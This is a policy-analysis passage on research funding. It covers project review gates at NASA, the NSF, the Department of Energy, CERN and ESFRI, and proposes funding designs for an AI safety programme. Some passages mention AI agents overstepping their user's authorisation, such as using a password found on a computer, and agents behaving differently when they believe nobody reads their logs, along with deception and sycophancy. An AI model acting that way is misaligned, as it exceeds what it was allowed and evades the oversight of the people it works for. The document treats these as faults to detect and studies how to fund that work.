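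### Whether gates reduce overruns

GAO's *NASA* (2025) examined the 53 major projects that had completed development since 2009 and found that most avoided significant overruns after passing Key Decision Point C. Three of the projects accounted for almost half of the total overruns.

NASA adopted the 70% rule in 2009, so the timing fits the idea that gates help. But the agency also changed other things, including how much it relied on immature technology, and there is no comparison group of similar projects without gates. The evidence is much less encouraging for the most expensive and highest-priority projects, where a funder most needs gates to work. GAO still finds that NASA struggles to control them.

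Annual totals of cost overruns can fall simply because projects finish and leave the count. NASA's combined overruns fell from $7.6 billion in 2023 to $4.4 billion in 2024, but GAO's *NASA Assessments of Major Projects* (2024) attributes this mainly to the completion of two projects with $3.6 billion of overruns. All other changes added about $0.4 billion. The total should drop again in 2027, when the Orion crew capsule, with about $3.5 billion of overruns, leaves the count. A funder that tracks its own programme should therefore follow each group of projects from start to finish rather than compare annual totals.

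The NSF has better results on cost. All 21 projects that GAO reviewed stayed within their authorised totals between June 2024 and July 2025, according to GAO's *Schedule Delays Continue for Some Major and Midscale Research Infrastructure Projects* (2026). However, four of the seven major projects under construction fell behind by 4 to 27 months, and five of the 21 reduced their scope. In Antarctica, the NSF will now put up one building instead of the six it had planned. GAO lists scheduling and design problems among the reasons, so the overrun rule may not be the main cause there. But in 2019 GAO linked some scope reductions to that rule. Projects under a strict cost limit can still go wrong, with the problems appearing as delays or reduced scope instead of overspending.

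The Department of Energy's offices can be roughly compared because their projects pass through the same approval gates, called Critical Decisions. In 2009 GAO took the Office of Science, which builds the accelerators, off its list of high-risk programmes, but it kept the offices responsible for nuclear weapons and for cleaning up nuclear waste on the list. The offices' projects are very different, and some of the waste plants had no real precedent. Still, projects that pass through the same gates evidently turn out well in one office and poorly in another.

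### How often gates stop anything

Orion's overrun is about half of its $6.8 billion baseline, far above the 30% threshold, yet the spacecraft carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. NASA did cancel a project to test electric aircraft engines, although that project had reported no new overruns or delays that year.

GAO counted seven more projects, out of 36, that NASA had stopped or planned to pause. They included Mars Sample Return, as well as a small space station and an upgraded rocket for the Artemis Moon missions. GAO attributes the Artemis decisions mainly to a new plan for reaching the Moon, along with expected delays. It doesn't attribute any of them to a failed Key Decision Point.

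One of the stopped projects was a launch tower. NASA had reported no overrun on it, although GAO calculated that the contractor's costs could exceed the baseline by more than $100 million. If the decision to stop had waited until reported costs crossed the official threshold, construction would have continued for longer.

Gates sometimes stop projects at the design stage. In December 2010 the National Science Board refused to fund further design of an underground laboratory in a former gold mine in South Dakota, and the NSF withdrew. The Department of Energy is now building a neutrino detector in the same mine. DARPA probably stops teams much more often, since its contracts make that easy, but it does not seem to publish a count.

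A funder can also tie payments to milestones and later drop the milestones. The Commerce Department pays chip manufacturers when they reach agreed milestones. GAO checked 24 of these payments and found that 18 matched the agreements, five were lower and one was $9 million higher, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Reportedly Paid Trump Jr.-Linked Startup $35M* (2026). But the department also renegotiated agreements with 14 recipients, and in August 2025 it dropped the outstanding milestones for six Intel projects as part of a deal for a government stake in the company.

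For AI safety, this suggests putting most of the review effort into early decisions about whether to continue small awards, when little is lost by stopping and no group has yet formed to defend the work.

### Gates for a programme on evaluating AI agents

Suppose a government spends £12 million over three years on tests that reveal whether an AI agent will do things its user hasn't authorised, such as using a password it found on the computer. Six teams each receive £50,000 a month, or £10.8 million in total. The other £1.2 million pays for independent testers, who don't develop tests of their own.

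| Month | What the team must show | What ends its funding | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | The testers can run the team's test from written instructions and get similar results on two agents | They still can't after a month of corrections | The testers |
| 12 | The test catches at least 14 of 20 agents with planted faults and wrongly flags at most 2 of 20 sound ones | Two failures, on different sets of agents | The testers run it, and a panel checks that the trial was fair |
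| 24 | The test predicts how often newly released agents overstep in real work, better than a simple guess | Its predictions are no better than the guess | The panel |

The panel's five members are a statistician, a computer security specialist, someone from an organisation that would use the tests, and two AI safety researchers from abroad. A named official who did not design the programme makes the final decision and must publish their reasons if they depart from the panel's advice. If fewer than two teams pass at 12 months, the official closes the programme and opens a call for different approaches.

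The first gate is deliberately easy to pass. A test that only its inventors can run is of little use to a regulator, and six months is long enough to find out whether others can run it.

The second needs a retry because 20 agents is a small sample. Suppose a team has a good test, which catches 80% of faulty agents and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. The team has a 91% chance of catching at least 14 of 20 and a 92% chance of raising no more than two false alarms, so its chance of passing is about 84%. If six teams had tests this good, the funder would expect about one to fail by chance. A second attempt raises each team's chance of passing to about 98%. It helps weak tests only slightly. A test that catches half of the faulty agents, with the same false alarm rate, would pass about 5% of the time with one attempt and 10% with two.

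At 24 months, the simple guess is that a new agent will overstep as often as the previous version did. If the previous version overstepped in 4% of tasks and the new one does so in 1%, a team whose test predicted 1.5% beats that guess. The trial has to be large, because 100 tasks might produce only one incident or none. In 2,000 tasks, a 1% rate would produce about 20 incidents, enough to place the true rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.5%.

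The funder should also decide now how to use the money left over if a team stops early. A team that stops gets three months' pay, £150,000, so that its researchers can write up what they learned and find other work. If it stops at 12 months, that leaves £1.05 million, enough to fund the next applicant on a reserve list for 21 months. At 24 months only £450,000 would be left, which is too little for a new team to achieve much, but the funder could use it to run the surviving tests on more agents.

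### What is likely to go wrong

Teams will work towards whatever the gate measures. If they know which faults the testers tend to plant, they will build tests for those faults. The testers should therefore keep the 40 agents secret and include kinds of fault that the teams haven't seen. They should also retrain the sound agents on something harmless, because otherwise a test might detect the retraining instead of the fault.

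A measure can also be a bad proxy when nobody is gaming it. The Commerce Department required Vulcan Elements, a magnet manufacturer, to spend $50 million on equipment before it received $35 million. The company found cheaper machinery, spent about $42 million and got the money after the department waived the requirement, IBTimes UK reported. The waiver may have been sensible, since Vulcan says it secured twice the planned production capacity, and a requirement based on capacity would not have needed one. The exception attracted suspicion because Donald Trump Jr. is a partner in a firm that had invested in Vulcan, although the firm denies any involvement.

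New models will make some of the criteria outdated. An agent that looked advanced when the programme began may be obsolete by the first gate, and a test that works on it may be useless to a regulator assessing its successors. The criteria should therefore refer to the most capable agents available three months before each gate, without naming them. If progress makes a target pointless, the panel could revise it once, for every team and before anyone has seen results. It should publish the old target beside the new one, because the new one alone can hide a delay. NASA's experimental quiet supersonic aircraft flew a year after its revised date, but more than three and a half years after its original one.

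A panel member's laboratory could be next on the reserve list, and would then receive money if another team failed. The funder should bar panel members, testers and their laboratories from receiving any of the programme's grants until the programme ends. Some of the best candidates will refuse to serve on those terms, which is one reason to look abroad and in neighbouring fields. The secret trial also reduces the effect of conflicts of interest, because it leaves the panel less to decide at 12 months.

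Numerical targets also penalize exploratory work. A team might discover in its tenth month that agents behave differently when they believe nobody will read their logs, but still have no working test. The funder could give one of the six places to exploratory research and exempt it from the numerical targets, which aren't relevant to its work. At 12 and 24 months, the panel would ask whether the team had found anything that should change what the other teams are doing, and at least one of those teams would have to confirm it. The exploratory team could still lose its funding if it failed this review.

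## Keeping the list current between full exercises

A project can pass every review even though its research area should no longer be on the list. Someone may have solved the problem, or a cheaper approach may have appeared. The committee that wrote the list has usually disbanded by then, so the sponsor must correct it alone unless another body has that job.

### Who looks after a published ranking

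| Body | How often it returns to the list | What it may change |
|---|---|---|
| US High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (until 2025) | Two to four meetings a year | It advised the agencies at any time and had to approve each new P5 report |
| National Academies mid-term assessment | Once, about halfway through the decade | Nothing on the list. It reports on how the agencies are following it |
| CERN Council | Yearly progress reports and a full update every six or seven years | The whole strategy and, by separate decisions, what CERN builds |
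| ESFRI, Europe's forum on research infrastructures | A new edition every two to five years | It adds projects and reviews those already listed |

A mid-term assessment has the least power. The Academies appoint a new committee for it, but the committee can't change the survey's priorities or recommendations (Thomas 2016, *Decadal Survey Midterm Assessment Highlights Dilemmas of Game-Changing Astronomy*). The 2016 committee found that astronomers' expensive top priorities were producing outstanding discoveries but leaving less money for medium-sized projects. It could warn the agencies about this but could not move a medium-sized project up the list. The restriction stops disappointed groups from reopening the ranking every five years, but it also leaves mistakes in place for the full ten years.

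US law provides a partial remedy by requiring NASA to ask each survey committee to name conditions or events, such as large cost growth or a scientific advance, that would justify re-examining its priorities. SpacePolicyOnline calls these "trip-wires". The committee members, who know why they ranked a project first, therefore decide what would justify reconsidering it before anyone knows who would gain. NASA still chooses whether to ask the Academies for the re-examination.

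CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, involves its funders more directly. Through the CERN Council, its member governments approved the first European strategy in 2006 and updated it in 2013, 2020 and May 2026. The latest update took 26 months and drew on more than 260 written submissions, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). The interval between updates isn't fixed, and in 2020 the Council asked for annual progress reports partly to judge when to begin the next one.

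Governments can adopt a strategy without committing money to it. CERN Council's *The 2026 Update of the European Strategy for Particle Physics* (2026) describes the strategy as a "scientific vision" that commits no member state to funding, and every project needs a separate decision. The preferred next project is the FCC-ee, a 91-kilometre ring that would collide electrons with positrons. The Council hopes to decide on it by 2028, after CERN has sought pledges from governments.

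The Council had also asked for alternatives in order of priority, in case the preferred collider proved infeasible or uncompetitive. The strategy group named a reduced FCC-ee, about 15% cheaper to build, as the first alternative. It declined to rank the other four because the best one would depend on why the FCC-ee had failed. That is reasonable, but if pledges fell 30% short, the reduced version would still cost too much and the Council would have no agreed order for the rest. The group could have made one ranking for a shortage of money and another for a technical failure.

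ESFRI puts a time limit on each project instead. It selects projects it expects to start implementation within ten years, and those that do can become "landmarks", according to *Launch of Roadmap update for Research Infrastructures*. For the edition due in December 2026, ESFRI assessed whether the projects it added in 2016 should become landmarks and reviewed those added in 2018 and 2021, as its chair, Martínez (2024), set out. As with DARPA contracts that lapse by default, supporters of a stalled project have to make the case for keeping it.

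### The end of P5's parent committee

The High Energy Physics Advisory Panel (HEPAP) had advised the US government since 1967, and P5 was one of its subpanels. According to Murayama (2026), in *DPF*, HEPAP's chair recommended P5's chair, helped choose its members and sat on it. P5 disbanded after each report, but HEPAP kept meeting and could tell the agencies when their plans no longer matched the ranking.

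The Department of Energy terminated HEPAP on 8 August 2025, along with its committees for fusion, nuclear physics, biological and environmental research, basic energy sciences, and computing. *DOE Consolidates Office of Science Advisory Committees* (McKenzie, 2025) reported that President Trump had told agencies in February 2025 to eliminate unnecessary advisory committees that no law required. A single Office of Science Advisory Committee replaced all six and first met on 27 March 2026, more than seven months after HEPAP ended.

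The new committee formally inherited HEPAP's functions, but it reports only to the department, whereas HEPAP also reported to the NSF. P5 ranked projects that needed money from both agencies, including CMB-S4, which had suffered from having no clear leader. The new committee has about 20 members for all six fields and began with three subcommittees, on facilities, quantum information and the Genesis Mission. None deals only with particle physics. The Department of Energy's *Advisory Committee Charter* requires the committee to get the department's approval before forming another.

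The facilities subcommittee is making its own ranking. Darío Gil (2026), the department's under secretary for science, asked it to identify the most important new facilities in any field over the next ten years if $2 billion, $4 billion or $6 billion were available, and to consider how well they fit the administration's priorities. The Fermilab neutrino experiment alone is estimated to cost $3.3 billion, more than the lowest of these sums, so some fields' favourites would probably get nothing.

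A good argument for this exercise is that someone has to choose between fields, and a committee that meets in public is better suited to do so than an official. In 2023 the department asked each of the old committees to assess its own field's proposals for scientific potential and readiness, but none of them could say whether a particle detector deserved money more than a fusion facility.

The drawback is a loss of detailed knowledge and trust. Kay Kinoshita, a former HEPAP member, told Crease in *Is Donald Trump conducting a 'blitzkrieg' on science?* that the old system made physicists feel heard and kept the agencies mostly in line with the community's consensus. Michael Lubell, a physicist who studies science policy, expected the new members to judge programmes by their ideological conformity. So far, the choice of chair doesn't support his prediction, since Persis Drell used to run the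 SLAC accelerator laboratory and coined the name P5. But her committee's instructions formally make political priorities a factor in the ranking.

Meanwhile, P5's list has come apart. It ranked five major new projects in 2023, and two and a half years later none was going ahead as recommended. Rameika (2026), in *HEP to DPF*, gave the department's position on each:

1. CMB-S4. The department and the NSF have ended it and are supporting smaller upgrades.
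2. A second phase of the neutrino experiment. The department won't consider it until the first phase is nearly complete, after 2030.
3. A collider abroad to study the Higgs boson. The department is considering how much it can afford to contribute.
4. A larger dark matter detector. The department has paused it.
5. An extension of the IceCube neutrino telescope at the South Pole. The department isn't involved, and Murayama lists the project as on hold.

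Rameika expected existing projects and their operation to use all the available money for the next five years, so the end of HEPAP didn't cause the gap between the ranking and the budget. But with a gap this large, physicists need to agree on what should come first now, and no official body has the specific task of asking them.

P5 planned for one revision, recommending that a panel meet later in the decade to consider the US share of the collider abroad, new test facilities and the future of Fermilab's accelerators together. The department instead intends to use separate panels for the collider and for Fermilab, and none for test facilities in the near term. The two panels could each produce a sensible plan but count on the same money.

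The American Physical Society has held three community meetings since mid-2025 to fill part of the gap. Physicists can exchange views with officials there, but the meetings have no power to approve a ranking. The department also merged its particle and nuclear physics offices in March 2026. According to Murayama, nuclear physicists fear that the neutrino experiment will overwhelm their field, and particle physicists fear that a new nuclear physics collider will hold theirs back. The committee that wrote the nuclear physicists' plan no longer exists either.

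Astronomers kept their mid-term assessment, and in June 2026 NASA's *Call for Experts* (2026) invited suggestions for the committee that will review progress on Astro2020. The law requires the National Academy of Sciences to assess NASA's science divisions every five years, but no law required HEPAP. The president's order made that distinction, so an AI safety funder that wants its list to outlast a change of government should try to get the reviewing body written into law.

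### The 2019 roadmap for AI research

*A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (Gil and Selman, 2019) reports the results of three workshops where AI researchers considered what the country should fund over the next two decades. It names three research priorities. "Integrated intelligence" means combining separate AI skills and building shared stores of knowledge that machines can use. "Meaningful interaction" covers teamwork between people and machines, including machine behaviour that users can correct. "Self-aware learning" means systems that can judge their own uncertainty and learn from small amounts of data.

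Less than a year later, OpenAI's GPT-3 showed that one network trained on a huge amount of text could translate, answer questions and write simple programs. ChatGPT followed in 2022. Models got most of their general knowledge from such text, so developers had far less need for the purpose-built knowledge stores the workshops had wanted. The roadmap's goals have held up better than its methods, since researchers still want models that can be corrected and can estimate their own uncertainty. Safety had a small place in the plan, and the summary of recommendations mentions "AI safety engineering" only as an example of an interdisciplinary subject that students might be encouraged to study.

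Its advice on people and equipment has lasted much better. Gil and Selman warned that universities lacked the data and computing that companies had, and that professors were leaving for industry. They proposed shared national resources and research centres, each with ten years of funding and about 100 faculty, 200 engineers and 500 students. A government could adopt most of that today. A research community can apparently plan its laboratories and training a decade ahead, even when it can't predict which methods researchers will use.

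### How quickly an AI safety list ages

The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they would grow tenfold in a year, 32-fold during an 18-month decadal survey and about 150-fold in the 26 months that the European strategy took.

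A list of research problems doesn't go out of date nearly that fast. The yearly update of the Singapore Consensus kept its three main areas and added a fourth. In 2025, people wanted to know whether a model was deceiving them, and they still do. But the amount of progress a given sum will buy can change within months.

New results can change an area's ranking between full exercises. In an August 2026 experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues set AI agents to work on ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Suppose experts had given such an area 4 out of 5 for importance and 3 for tractability, for a promise score of 12. Raising tractability to 4.5 would increase the score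 to 18, enough for tenth place in the 2025 expert survey.

That doesn't necessarily mean the area should get more grants. If agents can do the work cheaply, companies may do it without public money, and a funder might achieve more by paying people to define and measure faults that nobody can yet score. The result also concerns small models and faults that researchers already knew how to measure, so it is weak evidence about problems with no agreed test. Those problems might fall in a ranking simply because other areas had become easier.

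### What frequent revision costs

A doctorate takes about five years. If DARPA keeps to its plan of revising AI Forge's challenges every six months, the list will change ten times in that period. Suppose each revision had a 10% chance of dropping a student's subject. The subject would then have a 35% chance of surviving all ten revisions, compared with 59% if DARPA revised the list once a year, so a sensible student would choose a safer subject.

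Funders can avoid most of this harm by applying a new list only to new money. How often it is useful to revise the list then depends on how much money becomes available each year. If grants start at different times, that is half the budget with two-year grants but only a fifth with five-year grants. US particle physics now has almost no uncommitted money for a new ranking to guide. According to Rameika's figures, projects and facility operations took so much of the 2026 budget that research funding fell by 8%.

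Revision also takes experts' time. ESFRI reviewed 30 of its landmarks in three batches between 2022 and 2024, and was still finishing the third when work began on the 2026 roadmap. ESFRI (2024) called the workload on its groups "challenging" because the same people had to serve on every panel. AI safety has far fewer specialists to share the work.

Some of the changes in the ranking would be noise. With three or four raters per area, repeating the 2025 survey a month later would have produced a different order even if nothing had happened in the field. A funder that followed each new ranking closely would be moving some money at random.

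### Formats by speed and depth

| Format | Time | Participants | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid expert consultation | Weeks to a few months | A few authors | Judging what one development means |
| Workshop | Two days, plus preparation and writing | Invited speakers | Finding gaps and new problems |
| Department of Energy facilities ranking | About eight months | A subcommittee, with community input | Choosing among known large projects |
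| European particle physics strategy | 26 months | A strategy group and over 260 submissions | Agreeing on one very large commitment |
| Decadal survey | Up to three years | About 150 experts for Astro2020 | Building a costed programme for a whole field |

The National Academies, best known for the slowest of these, used the two fastest for AI security in 2026. In April they held a two-day workshop at the NSF's request, with speakers from companies including Microsoft, Meta and Qualcomm. D'Amico (2026) says in *Securing AI Systems* that the workshop will contribute to a paper on research priorities and gaps. That should help the NSF see what its programmes are missing, but two days of talks can't establish which gap matters most.

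*Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026), a rapid consultation released in June, has three authors, who are personally responsible for its content. A funder can get an informed answer this way while the question is still open, but three other people might disagree. Such a consultation would be a good way to decide whether a new attack method has made one research area urgent, but a poor way to rank a hundred areas.

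### A two-speed schedule

An AI safety funder could keep two lists, one slow and one fast. A full exercise every four years would produce the slow list and take no more than one year. This list would cover training, computing, secure facilities and a few hard problems that need steady work whatever the latest models can do. The exercise would also set the criteria, their weights and the share of the budget that can be allocated using the fast list.

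A standing panel of about 12 people would revise the fast list every six months. Panel members could re-score how tractable an area is, add a new area or retire one that researchers have solved. They could not end existing grants or take money from the slow list. To save time, they would re-score an area only if someone had submitted evidence of a change. An area would move between the top, middle and bottom tiers only if its new score was clearly outside the old margin of error, or if its score crossed the tier boundary in two consecutive rounds.

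A funder with £30 million a year might allocate £18 million through the slow list and £12 million through the fast list, or £6 million at each revision. The slow list's 60% share is a judgement. A funder that expects AI to transform research within three years would choose a smaller share, and one whose main worry is a shortage of trained people would choose a larger share.

Some events should trigger a revision before the next scheduled one. The full committee would agree on these triggers in advance, as NASA's survey committees are asked by law to do.

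| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| Independent testers confirm that a method removes at least 80% of the failures an area was meant to address, on current leading models | The panel re-scores the area within six weeks, and the funder holds back new calls in it until then |
| A serious incident has a cause that no listed area covers | Three outside experts report within two months on whether to add one |
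| The independent cost estimate for a large facility rises by 25% | The panel compares it again with everything the extra money would displace |
| The budget falls outside every scenario in the full exercise | The full committee reconvenes |
| More than a quarter of the areas have changed tier since the last full exercise | The next full exercise starts early |

None of these triggers depends on a general measure of AI capability. A trigger set for each doubling of METR's time horizon would go off more than three times a year, whether or not anything had changed for safety researchers. As at the review gates, the testers should use faults that the method's inventors haven't seen.

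Suppose AI agents find a fix for sycophancy 14 months into the programme, and testers confirm that it works. The panel removes sycophancy from the fast list, and the next £2 million meant for it goes to checking whether the fix still works after companies retrain their models. A doctoral student already working on sycophancy keeps their funding and can move to the new question.

The panel should decide whether a trigger has been met, because a sponsor might ignore one that embarrasses it. The sponsor could still reject the panel's advice, but it would have to publish its reasons within 30 days. If several agencies or governments pay for the research, they should appoint the panel jointly and agree that none of them can dissolve it before its successor has met.
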